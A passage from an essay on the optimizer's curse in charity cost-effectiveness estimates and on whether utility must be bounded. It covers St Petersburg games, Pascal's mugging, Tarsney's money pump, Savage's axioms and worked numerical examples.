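The proof of the general result takes two steps. Let C be the chosen option and T the truly best one. C's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value. Replacing C's true value with T's cannot increase this difference, because T's true value is at least as high. Replacing C's estimate with T's cannot increase it either, because C had the highest estimate. The difference is now the error in T's estimate, which is zero on average, so C's overestimate must average zero or more.

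The problem shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart produce an average overestimate of 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. In the original paper, the overestimate was 0.22. With gaps of three standard deviations, it is only 0.07. Shared errors also reduce the problem because they do not change the ranking if they affect every estimate equally, as when a mistaken assumption about malaria inflates them all by the same amount.

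*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen option but does not necessarily lead a donor to choose the wrong one. Decisions do suffer, however, when some estimates are much noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, demonstrates this with a simulation of 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The error in the estimates has a standard deviation of 50 lives per million dollars for the 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones.

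The speculative charities are no better on average, but one of them has the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored all of them and gave to the best-looking grounded charity would save nearly twice as many lives. The remedy is the one that Smith and Winkler recommended, which is to combine each estimate with a prior before ranking the options. When the prior mean is zero, this multiplies each estimate by

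1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The factor is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to match a grounded one after scaling. Karnofsky's formula is the special case in which the true values have a spread of 1 and the errors have a spread of X.

The factor depends only on the ratio of the spread of true effects to the spread of errors. If the speculative charities' true effects had also been four times as spread out, their factor would be 0.8 too, and they would deserve most of the top places. Defenders of long shots can argue that speculative causes do differ that much, and one comment on titotal's post makes a similar point. But nobody observes the true effects. Donors see only estimates that mix real differences with errors, and the two are harder to separate in more speculative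 fields.

### Choosing the prior

BeerAdvocate can calculate its average from millions of reviews, but its choice of ten imaginary reviews is a judgement. Karnofsky believes that the site once used a larger number, and says the rankings changed dramatically when it switched. For a deworming charity, even the average is disputable, because it could cover deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has measured any of these averages.

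David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, calculated how much the prior can matter. He started with an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, save a life for about $100, and assumed that this put them in the top 5% for cost-effectiveness. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, a typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500. Two donors who accept the same estimate could therefore disagree by a factor of 17 about what to expect from a charity they know nothing else about.

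Some people say they have no strong prior and can therefore take estimates more or less literally. Karnofsky disagrees because everyone has seen the results of some of their own actions and so knows something about how much good actions usually do. But he doubts that anyone can turn all this knowledge into a formula without losing much of it, and would rather state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

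Titotal points out that intuitions also contain errors, so ranking charities by gut feeling is still subject to the optimizer's curse. Any correction for the curse requires further estimates, which could make the final answer worse. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic for the poorly understood uncertainties that donors face. These objections are strongest for speculative benefits, where the correction would be largest.

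### A dispute about the inputs

Scaling down weakly supported estimates is compatible with maximising expected value. Ord complained that Karnofsky's post conflated the question of whether to choose the option with the highest expected value with the question of how to calculate that value, when only the second was in dispute. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, replied that the objection was practical but still very general. Expected value may be the right goal, he argued, but explicit calculations of it are usually too unreliable to act on.

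A fanatic could therefore accept Karnofsky's whole argument. Scaling down penalises estimates for poor support, not for risk, and the best option is still the one with the highest adjusted value. If an estimate of 100 has an error of only 0.1, the normal formula reduces it to 99, and the fanatic should still act on it even if the value comes entirely from a tiny chance of a vast benefit.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to adjusting a probability for one's doubts and then simply maximising expected value, because people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Karnofsky's alternative, which he calls cluster thinking, is to look at a decision from several perspectives and weigh the conclusions, limiting the influence of any uncertain perspective. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty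 would then count for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

In support, Karnofsky cites successful forecasters, who combine many models. A commenter on titotal's post replies that these forecasters combine predictions, not decisions. If a donor gives 1% credence to the model with the factor of 100,000 and averages the models' values, that model alone contributes a factor of 1,000 and still dominates the average. To prevent that, the donor has to limit the model's influence by some rule other than expected value.

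### How charity evaluators adjust their estimates

GiveWell makes most of its adjustments to individual inputs, without a formal prior. Its 2023 report *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives several examples. Long-term follow-ups of one trial found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and the children's schooling improved too little to explain it. It multiplies the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on child deaths by 0.74, but makes almost no adjustment for seasonal malaria medicine.

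Noah Haber, who won a prize in a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed judging each programme by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of its possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell declined because its inputs already include a discount for weak evidence, so Haber's rule would penalise the same weakness twice. That is a good answer if the inputs are GiveWell's considered beliefs, but GiveWell found that some were not. For example, it had cut the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria because of very noisy tests of insecticide resistance. Titotal also worries that if one programme remains much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, choosing between them by their best estimates may still favour the more uncertain one.

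GiveWell has continued to make such adjustments. Trials found that vitamin A supplements reduced child deaths by 19% on average, but in 2026 GiveWell estimated a reduction of 1% to 11% in the places it models. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that also funds global health, compared its methods with GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average only 1.11 times GiveWell's own. GiveWell discounts weak evidence more heavily, but it also counts indirect benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out, and these differences largely cancel. The close agreement is therefore poor evidence that either organisation has chosen the right discount.

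A better test is to compare predictions with results. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), its staff describe four such checks:

| Programme | Result compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | About 8,000 deaths averted instead of 4,000, mainly because costs were half as high |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About a third as many users as expected |
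| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | About as cost-effective as expected, or slightly more |
| Help with supplying a pneumonia drug in Tanzania | About as cost-effective as expected |

If GiveWell had done nothing about the optimizer's curse, most of its grants should have done less good than it estimated, but only one of these four did. Four grants are too few to settle the matter, and the checks rely partly on models. For the vaccination programme, GiveWell updated the costs and enrolment figures but had no new trial measuring deaths. Still, the original estimates seem to have been wrong by factors of two or three at most, and the staff describe even these as noisy.

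GiveWell could discover these errors because people can count vaccinated children and test household water for chlorine. A foundation that funds research to prevent a catastrophe decades from now has no comparable record of past predictions. If the catastrophe never comes, the foundation still won't know whether its grant prevented it, or whether it should have divided its original estimate by ten or by a million.

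## The arguments that utility must have a limit

A donor who heavily discounts weak estimates will still back a long shot if its expected value remains high enough after the discount. A limit on utility can prevent this even when the evidence is good. Suppose that doing nothing has a utility of 0, a safe bet has a utility of 1, and no outcome has a utility above 100. A long shot with less than a 1% chance of success, and no effect otherwise, then has an expected utility below 1, so the safe bet is better however large the long shot's potential benefit.

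A limit on utility would be convenient for anyone who wants to resist Pascal's mugger, but that is no reason to believe in one. The more serious arguments are meant to show that people whose utility has no limit face problems, and these arguments prove different things.

### Menger's new game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that the original St Petersburg game is worth about 4 dollars if a player's utility is the logarithm of the prize, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that this solution depends on the particular prizes, because the bank can offset the diminishing utility of larger prizes by making the prizes grow faster.

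| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Original prize | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 | $32 |
| Its logarithmic utility | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| New prize | $7 | $55 | $2,981 | $8.9 million | $79 trillion |
| Its logarithmic utility | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of a prize with a utility of 2, a 1/4 chance of one with a utility of 4, a 1/8 chance of one with a utility of 8, and so on. Its expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without end. Any utility function with no upper limit allows a gamble with infinite expected utility, because there is always some prize with at least the utility needed at each step. If no prize can have a utility above 100, the expected utility can't exceed 100 either, because it is an average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

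Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger's paper contains mathematical errors and that logarithmic utility does resolve the modified games. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility would never risk being left with nothing. But the same player would pay any fee that left them at least one cent, however rich they were. The table shows that the expected utility of the prizes is infinite, whatever mistakes Menger made.

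Another reply is that nobody should believe the offer. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argues that a rational person would refuse to pay a large entrance fee because they would not expect the bank to pay out, so their refusal does not show that valuing money in proportion to its amount is absurd. This explains why people refuse to play, but Hájek and Smithson's reply still applies, because even the slightest credence in the promise makes the offer's expected value infinite.

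Infinite expected utility is not a contradiction in itself, but it can leave a gamble with no fair price. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin who values money in proportion to its amount and is bidding for a ticket to the original game. A version of the game that stops after 100 flips is worth 100 dollars to her, and one that stops after a million flips is worth a million. The ticket is better than any such version, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it is certain to pay only a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything Lin values above all finite sums, such as true love. Every possible bid is therefore either too low or too high.

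### A prospect better than all its outcomes

Menger's argument applies to people who maximise expected utility. Tarsney shows that fanaticism alone creates the same problem, so a fanatic cannot escape it by following some other rule.

Suppose winning a gamble gives you some number of years of happy life, and losing means immediate death. According to fanaticism, there is some number of years such that a 1/4 chance of living that long is better than one year for certain. For someone who maximises expected years, 5 years is enough. A 1/8 chance of 41 years is then better than 5 years for certain, a 1/16 chance of 657 years is better than 41 for certain, and so on. Fanatics with other attitudes to risk need different numbers, but fanaticism guarantees that suitable ones exist.

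Now suppose a game awards 1 year if a coin takes one flip to land heads, 5 years if it takes two, 41 if it takes three, and so on down the list. The fanatic will prefer this game to every prize in it. For example, the fanatic already prefers a 1/16 chance of 657 years, with death otherwise, to 41 years for certain. The game offers the same 1/16 chance of 657 years, and in every other case it gives at least one year instead of death. By stochastic dominance the game is better than that gamble, and by transitivity it is better than 41 years for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize on the list.

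This argument doesn't rely on expected utility, so changing the formula for combining probabilities and utilities doesn't help. Beckstead and Thomas also stress that problems of the St Petersburg kind arise from recklessness in general. Preferring a game to each of its possible results is odd, and Tarsney constructs a money pump to show that it is also irrational.

### The blue and green coins

Suppose someone offers three tickets that use the same list of prizes but start at different points:

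| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ticket | 1 year | 5 years | 41 years | … |
| Standard blue ticket | 5 years | 41 years | 657 years | … |
| Premium blue ticket | 41 years | 657 years | 21,025 years | … |

Both blue tickets depend on the same blue coin, so the premium ticket always pays more than the standard one. The green ticket depends on a separate coin. The fanatic must first choose one of the blue tickets. The standard ticket comes with no further choices, but a fanatic who chooses the premium ticket will see the result of the blue coin and may then swap the winnings for the green ticket before anyone flips the green coin.

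1. Suppose the premium ticket wins 657 years. The fanatic prefers the green ticket to any prize on the list, so they will swap. They would also swap 41 years, or 21,025.
2. The fanatic can predict this. Choosing the premium ticket therefore means ending up with the green one.
3. The standard blue ticket is better than the green ticket, because it has a larger prize at every probability. So the fanatic chooses the standard ticket.
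4. However the blue coin lands, they end up with less than if they had chosen the premium ticket and kept the winnings.

Stochastic dominance and transitivity explain why a fanatic prefers the green ticket to every prize. The rest of the argument uses three principles about sequences of choices. First, at a final choice, people should take the option they prefer. Second, at an earlier choice, they should treat their own predictable later choices as fixed. Third, people who have rational preferences and expect to keep choosing rationally will not take an action if every plan that includes it is stochastically dominated by some other available plan. Following the first two principles leads the fanatic to break the third. If all these principles are correct, fanatical preferences are irrational.

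One way out is resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute fanatic takes the premium ticket and keeps whatever it wins. But once they hold 657 years, they prefer the green ticket. This preference involves no weakness of will or mistake, yet they must refuse the swap because of an earlier decision. Tarsney doubts that past decisions have this kind of authority over present preferences. Russell and Isaacs say that resolute choice amounts to giving up, because decision theory would then guide only the single choice of a plan.

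Tarsney thinks the fanatic would do better to reject the third principle. If sound moral principles lead to fanaticism, perhaps the inability to control one's later choices is just bad luck. In a 2004 paper, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rationality doesn't always forbid dominated choices in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs find two arguments in that paper and think neither rescues people like Lin.

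One argument is that when infinitely many plans are available, each may be dominated by another, so nobody can be blamed for choosing a dominated one. This excuse is fair when it applies, but it doesn't apply to the blue and green coins. Keeping the premium ticket's winnings is the only plan that guarantees at least 41 years, so no other plan dominates it. The other argument treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate players, each of whom chooses rationally even though the combined result is bad. This argument doesn't depend on infinity, so it would equally excuse someone who pays three pennies to trade an apple for a banana, then a cherry, then the same apple again. A fanatic who uses it therefore loses a common defence of transitivity, which several arguments for fanaticism depend on.

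The fanatic can still accept the loss and defend transitivity in some other way. Tarsney would be open to this if the arguments for fanaticism were convincing, but still counts the money pump as strong evidence against fanaticism.

### What the axioms imply

Most economists justify expected utility with axioms about preferences, and some sets of axioms rule out unbounded utility. The best-known such set comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates behaves as if they had definite probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility.

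Savage's postulates also imply that utility is bounded, which Savage had not foreseen, according to *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993). The mathematician Peter Fishburn presented the result in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), and Savage added a footnote about it to the 1972 edition of his book. The economist Kenneth Arrow reported in 1971 that a similar set of axioms has the same consequence.

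Suppose a green ticket and a blue ticket have the same prizes in years (1, 5, 41, 657 and so on) but use separate coins. By Savage's seventh postulate, if someone prefers one option to every possible result of another, the first is at least as good as the second. The fanatic prefers the green ticket to every prize on the blue one, so green is at least as good as blue. Now suppose the green ticket's smallest prize rises from one year to two. The fanatic still prefers the blue ticket to every prize on the improved green ticket, so blue is at least as good as improved green. So the original green ticket is at least as good as the improved one, which contradicts Savage's other postulates.

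Bounded utility avoids the contradiction because no ticket can then be better than all its prizes, so Arrow's result supports a limit. But one can also avoid the contradiction by weakening completeness, the postulate that a person can rank any two options. Savage applied it to every conceivable way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including St Petersburg games. Wakker thinks this assumption causes the contradiction, and agrees with the economist Robert Aumann, who criticised completeness in 1962, that it is the most questionable condition in decision theory.

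Wakker proves that utility can be unbounded if completeness covers only options with finite expected utility, even if all of Savage's other postulates still hold. These options include bets with no upper limit on their payoffs, such as those whose payoffs follow a bell curve. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) had already given axioms that allow unbounded utility when every prospect has finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar change by analogy, noting that some mathematical curves have no well-defined area beneath them, but nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest number.

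Russell and Isaacs try to show that such restrictions miss the point. Their argument starts from Savage's sure-thing principle, which divides the possibilities into finitely many cases and compares two options, A and B, in each. If B is at least as good as A in every case, B is at least as good overall. If B is also better in some case that might occur, B is better overall. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this to infinite lists with one case for each whole number.

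Lin breaks the extended principle. She has won her ticket, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game, with 100 dollars added. Lin pays 50 dollars to travel there. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 dollars, so the swap would now bring her 116 dollars. Her own undecided ticket is worth more to her than that, so she refuses the swap and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

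Planning ahead doesn't solve her problem. Suppose Lin is about to learn what her ticket has won, and may then pay 100 dollars to swap it for one whose prize is still undecided. She knows she would swap whatever the result, so she would rather pay 50 dollars now to avoid hearing it. She would also reject the advice of a friend who had the same aims and had seen the result. Russell and Isaacs think that people who accept Savage's finite principle because it prevents such behaviour should accept its infinite version for the same reason.

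But the extended principle requires only what Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, which isn't quite the same as bounded utility. Limitedness forbids any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. For example, visiting the aquarium is twice as good as visiting the park, relative to staying at home, if an even chance of visiting the aquarium or staying at home is as good as a certain visit to the park.

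Ordinary bounded utilities satisfy this condition, but so do the preferences of Maggie, another of their characters. She thinks the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she always chooses the option with the greater chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. No single scale of numbers can represent her preferences. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the extended principle exactly when they can be represented by lists of bounded utilities, compared item by item like words in a dictionary.

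The principle therefore gives limited support to people who dislike long shots. Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the aquarium, and someone who considered heaven infinitely better than anything on Earth could likewise accept Pascal's wager. Ruling out such preferences requires adding the Archimedean axiom, which says that no prospect is infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs think this axiom is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics easier.

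Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne aren't sure about their own principle either. They describe a Methuselah who says he would give up a certain dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, as long as it offered enough extra years. His preference sounds sensible, but unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, it leads to the same trouble as Lin's preferences.

### The appeal to intuition

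Many people would reject fanaticism without hearing a formal argument against it. In one of Tarsney's examples, humanity can either have hundreds of millions of years of justice and happiness for certain, or take a gamble that offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and otherwise leads to immediate annihilation. Fanaticism implies that everyone should prefer the gamble if the better future is good enough.

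There are good reasons not to rely on this strong reaction. Wilkinson cites experiments on jurors and surgery that suggest people judge small probabilities badly. Russell and Isaacs add that people judge large quantities badly, citing an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. A long shot combines a minute probability with a huge quantity, so intuitions about it are likely to be especially unreliable.

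Bounded utility is also not the only possible explanation for the reaction. Someone might refuse the gamble because its probability is negligible, or because they want to be sure of a good outcome. Defenders of a limit sometimes say that it describes real people more accurately, and some cite a 1977 article by Aumann on the St Petersburg paradox. Russell and Isaacs doubt this, and reply that even if everyone alive had limited aims, a person with unlimited aims would not necessarily be irrational. The money pump and the axioms at least identify a problem with such a person's choices, whereas the appeal to intuition shows only that most people would choose differently.

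### If every prospect is finite

All the formal arguments use prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the coins in Tarsney's money pump stop after three flips, and a ticket with no heads by then pays nothing. For someone who maximises expected years, the green ticket is now worth

½ × 1 + ¼ × 5 + ⅛ × 41 = 6.875 years

The smallest prize on the premium ticket is 41 years, so this person would keep any prize and swap only if they won nothing. They can safely choose the premium ticket, and the money pump fails. Menger's game also has a finite expected utility if it must stop after a fixed number of flips. Savage's postulates no longer conflict with unbounded utility if they apply only to finite prospects.

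Someone certain to face only finite prospects could therefore be a fanatic without making any of these mistakes. But it is hard to be certain of that. Russell and Isaacs observe that questions with infinitely many possible answers are quite normal, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they next look out the window. They also think rationality concerns what people would endorse doing in hypothetical choices as well as what they will actually do. Russell similarly thinks people should take infinite cases seriously, because these cases show which principles of value can be true together. If this is right, a fanatic can be irrational without ever being offered a St Petersburg gamble.

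Even then, the arguments do not strictly require bounded utility. A person can refuse to rank St Petersburg games, as Wakker allows. Tarsney's money pump shows only that people should not prefer long shots without limit, and they could avoid this by having no preference either way in extreme cases. But if they must rank every pair of prospects by expected utility on a single numerical scale, their utility must have a limit.

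A limit on utility may make no difference to what someone chooses. Suppose a foundation values lives saved in proportion to their number up to 10¹⁰⁰ lives, then gives further lives less and less weight so that its utility never passes some ceiling. Because of that ceiling, nobody can use the blue and green coins against it. But it will still rank grants that save fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ lives exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, so it will prefer a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people to saving 100 people for certain. It would choose the certain rescue only if its limit were far lower, and these arguments don't show how low the limit should be.

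## What a limit on utility costs, and where it would lie

Anyone who accepts a limit on utility still has to decide where to put it, and a simple formula shows how much depends on that decision. Let V be the number of lives saved and c a number that the decision-maker chooses:

Utility = 1 − e^(−V/c)

Here e is the constant 2.718... and utility is 0 when nobody is saved, 0.63 when V equals c, and 0.95 when V is three times c. It never exceeds 1. While V is far below c, utility is almost exactly V/c, so each additional life saved adds about as much utility as the one before, and the limit makes no practical difference.

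Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 1/c. A probability p of saving vastly more than c lives has an expected utility of about p × 1. The long shot is therefore better only if

p > 1/c

Choosing c amounts to choosing a probability below which no benefit, however large, is worth more than one certain life. Suppose the long shot has a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in seven trillion:

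| | c = 10¹² lives | c = 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of saving one life for certain | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Expected utility of the long shot | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Better option | The certain life, by a factor of 7 | The long shot, by a factor of 14 |

The two columns use the same evidence about the long shot and differ only in c, which is also an invented number. Both values of c are larger than the number of people who have ever lived, so nobody has experience of choices that would help decide between them.

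The same threshold applies to Bostrom's Pascal, who puts the odds at one in 10¹⁶ and whose wallet is worth one happy day to him. He can refuse every promise if his c is below 10¹⁶ days (about 27 trillion years), but a large enough promise will persuade him if it is higher.

The threshold also rises with the certain benefit. If c is a trillion, a long shot needs odds better than one in a trillion to beat saving one person for certain, and better than one in a billion to beat saving 1,000.

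Ideally, something other than taste would set the limit. Russell mentions one candidate, discounting the value of future lives exponentially, as economists often do. At 1% a year, a population that stays at 8 billion is worth at most about 800 billion life-years, however long it lasts. But at 0.1% a year the maximum is 8 trillion, so the limit depends on which rate we choose. Discounting also doesn't limit the value of extra lives that a mugger offers to create immediately.

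### Caution near the upper limit

Beckstead and Thomas describe two offers that depend on the toss of the same fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Offer B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Suppose someone's utility follows the formula with c at 100 million years. Ten billion years of happiness is within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the limit, so the additional years in offer B can add no more than that. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the extra second lowers utility by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The person should therefore choose offer A, giving up an even chance of 10⁸⁰ years to avoid an even chance of one more bad second. People turn to a limit because they distrust tiny probabilities, but this choice doesn't involve any.

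*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) argues against fanaticism but rejects limits for the same reason. In Barrett's example, a donor can save 1,000 people for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research seems clearly better, but a limit can favour the rescue if saving 1,000 people would bring the world close enough to it.

This objection needs a stronger assumption than it seems to. If the world is already close to the limit, saving the 1,000 lives adds very little utility too. The rescue is better only if it closes more than 90% of the remaining gap to the limit. Under the exponential formula, that requires c to be below about 430 lives, a value nobody would choose. If c is a trillion, the certain benefit would have to be about 2.3 trillion lives to beat a 90% chance of saving any larger number.

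A higher limit therefore confines the extreme caution to comparisons between whole futures for humanity. But raising c tenfold also permits long shots with odds ten times worse. No value of c rules out the long shots people find absurd while still allowing every good bet at even odds.

Defenders of a limit can reply that nobody has a reliable sense of the difference between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸⁰ years. That is fair, since Wilkinson and others say the same about intuitions against fanaticism. But the reply also weakens the intuition that made a limit attractive, leaving only the arguments from infinite games and axioms.

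### Ancient Egypt

So far V has included only the lives that a choice would save. If utility belongs to whole outcomes, V should include everything of value in the world's history, even lives that ended long ago. Wilkinson argues that present choices would then depend absurdly on the past.

The argument adapts an old objection to averageism, the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. According to averageism, whether it is good to create a new person can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives affect the average. Prospective parents might then need to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have a child.

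Many limits on utility have a similar result. Take the formula V/(c + V), which also stays between 0 and 1, and let b be the value of everything the choice cannot affect, measured in lives. A vast benefit raises utility from b/(c + b) almost to 1, a gain of c/(c + b). One more life adds about c/(c + b)². The long shot is better only if its probability exceeds the ratio of these gains:

p > 1/(c + b)

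The more value there already is, the lower the threshold. Suppose c is a billion, and a long shot has a probability of 0.95 in a billion. Suppose also that 100 million people lived in ancient Egypt, and that historians do not know whether their lives were good or merely neutral, meaning neither good nor bad. The options then add these amounts of utility, in units of 10⁻¹⁰:

| | Egyptian lives were neutral (b = 0) | Egyptian lives were good (b = 100 million) | Unknown, with even odds |
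|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life for certain | 10.00 | 8.26 | 9.13 |
| Take the long shot | 9.50 | 8.64 | 9.07 |

A donor who doesn't know how the Egyptians lived should save the one person. If an excavation shows that their lives went well, the donor should switch to the long shot, even though neither option can help the Egyptians. Learning how they lived before donating would even be worth giving up about 2% of a life.

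If c is a trillion and the long shot has a one-in-seven-trillion chance of success, the donor would switch only if there were more than six trillion good lives in the background. Ancient Egypt had far fewer people than that, but distant galaxies might contain that many good lives. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection about places that no human action can reach.

The exponential formula avoids this result. Adding b to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor, e^(−b/c), so the ranking doesn't change. If b is uncertain but independent of both options, the donor can use the average of that factor, as long as the average is finite.

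### What one would learn

Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument describes someone who prefers a long shot while uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley, but who would lose that preference whatever they discovered. The argument is meant for people who think that adding a known background value should never change a ranking. But a person whose expected utilities are all finite cannot have such a preference. Their expected utility under uncertainty is an average of the expected utilities after each possible discovery, so if the certain rescue is better after every discovery, it is better beforehand too. The donor with the formula V/(c + V) avoids the problem because different discoveries about Egypt lead to different choices. With the exponential formula, every discovery leads to the same choice, and so does uncertainty. Wilkinson's case requires a background with tails so heavy that the long shot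 stochastically dominates, and the exponential formula gives no finite expected utility for such a background.

The exponential formula also gives no protection when the background is linked to the options. In another of Barrett's examples, someone is almost certain to be in a world of 10¹⁰ people, but has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being the only person in existence. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large. The other adds a single life if the person is alone. With c at 100 million, the large world is so close to the limit that 10⁶⁰ more lives add only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to utility, while the chance of adding one life if the person is alone adds about 10⁻²⁶ to expected utility. The formula therefore implies that the person should choose a one in 10¹⁸ chance of adding a single life over a near certainty of adding 10⁶⁰, which Barrett considers worse than fanaticism.

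Beckstead and Thomas give a less abstract example with the same structure. In a utopia with a well-documented happy past, historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid centuries of horror. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With a limit on utility, the second policy can be the better choice because, if the records are accurate, the world is already near the limit and further benefits add little. So a limit low enough to justify refusing the mugger may also require taking other long shots.

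### Whether suffering has a limit

The exponential formula protects Pascal against promises of huge benefits, but it makes him far more vulnerable to threats than maximising expected value would. It has an upper limit but no lower one, because e^(−V/c) grows without limit, and increasingly fast, as V falls below zero. Suppose c is a trillion and a stranger threatens to kill 100 trillion people, with a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being able to. The expected loss is a hundredth of a life, but someone with this utility function would sacrifice about 63 trillion lives to remove the threat.

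In expected utility theory, only linear and exponential utility functions preserve every ranking when a constant is added to all outcomes, and none of them has both an upper and a lower limit. A person who wants to limit both gains and losses must therefore let some background facts change their choices. Anyone who accepts an upper limit because of infinite games or Savage's axioms must also accept a lower one, since a coin game with ever larger penalties causes the same trouble as one with ever larger prizes.

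If utility has a lower limit, then once things are bad enough, a person will accept almost any increase in suffering for a small chance of escaping it altogether. Suppose losses mirror gains, so that N terrible lives have a utility of −(1 − e^(−N/c)), with c again at a trillion. A certainty of ten trillion terrible lives then has a utility of −0.99995. A gamble with a 99.99% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ terrible lives and a 0.01% chance of none has an expected utility of −0.9999, which is slightly better.

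Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than the caution at the top. They also doubt the idea behind it, because further years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad as they accumulate. Barrett agrees that each additional life of suffering is as bad as the last, and thinks fewer people would dispute this than the same claim about happy lives. One can defend a limit on the value of happiness by saying that there is eventually enough of it, but there is no equally natural defense of a limit on the badness of torture.

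### A claim about value or an attitude to risk

Some people who accept a limit believe that the world hardly improves once it contains enough good things. Beckstead and Thomas call this perhaps the most natural reason to refuse one of the devil's trades. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a classic defence of such a view about the length of a single life, although they are sceptical of it.

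A limit on utility is harder to believe in when utility depends on how many people are helped. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, endorses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that however many orphans a donor has already considered, there could always be another, whose welfare matters just as much. Giving that child's welfare less weight because so many other children exist seems arbitrary and unfair.

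Others mean that every orphan has the same value, but that additional orphans count for less and less when a donor weighs risky options. This avoids saying that anyone's welfare is less important. On this view, the donor will take hardly any risk to help the trillionth child, even though that child is worth as much as the first. Barrett leaves open whether this approach removes the arbitrariness or only moves it elsewhere.

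An appeal to risk aversion also depends on which theory of risk is correct. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, caution enters through a separate function that transforms the probabilities of outcomes and leaves their utility unchanged. A very cautious Pascal might square his odds of one in 10¹⁶ and treat them as one in 10³², but the mugger could still promise more than 10³² days. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, only a limit on utility would stop him, and in Buchak's theory such a limit is more naturally a claim about how good outcomes can be than about caution.

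The two readings can't always be separated. Russell observes that separating them requires a scale of value that doesn't depend on how people trade off risks, and some theories have no such scale. If calling one benefit twice as good as another only means that an even chance of the first is worth as much as the second for certain, then limited value and limited utility are the same thing.

People can also be unsure whether either kind of limit is correct. Baker examines the proposal that someone who is uncertain between moral theories should average the theories' verdicts, weighted by credence. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that value has a limit and 1% confident that lives add up without one. If the two theories measure value on a common scale, 1% of the unlimited value can still grow forever, so a large enough promise outweighs the alternatives again. Baker treats this as a problem for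 averaging across theories, not as a refutation of limits. But a donor who does average can avoid this result only by being certain of the limit, and no argument for one is strong enough to justify certainty.

### Counting only the difference one makes

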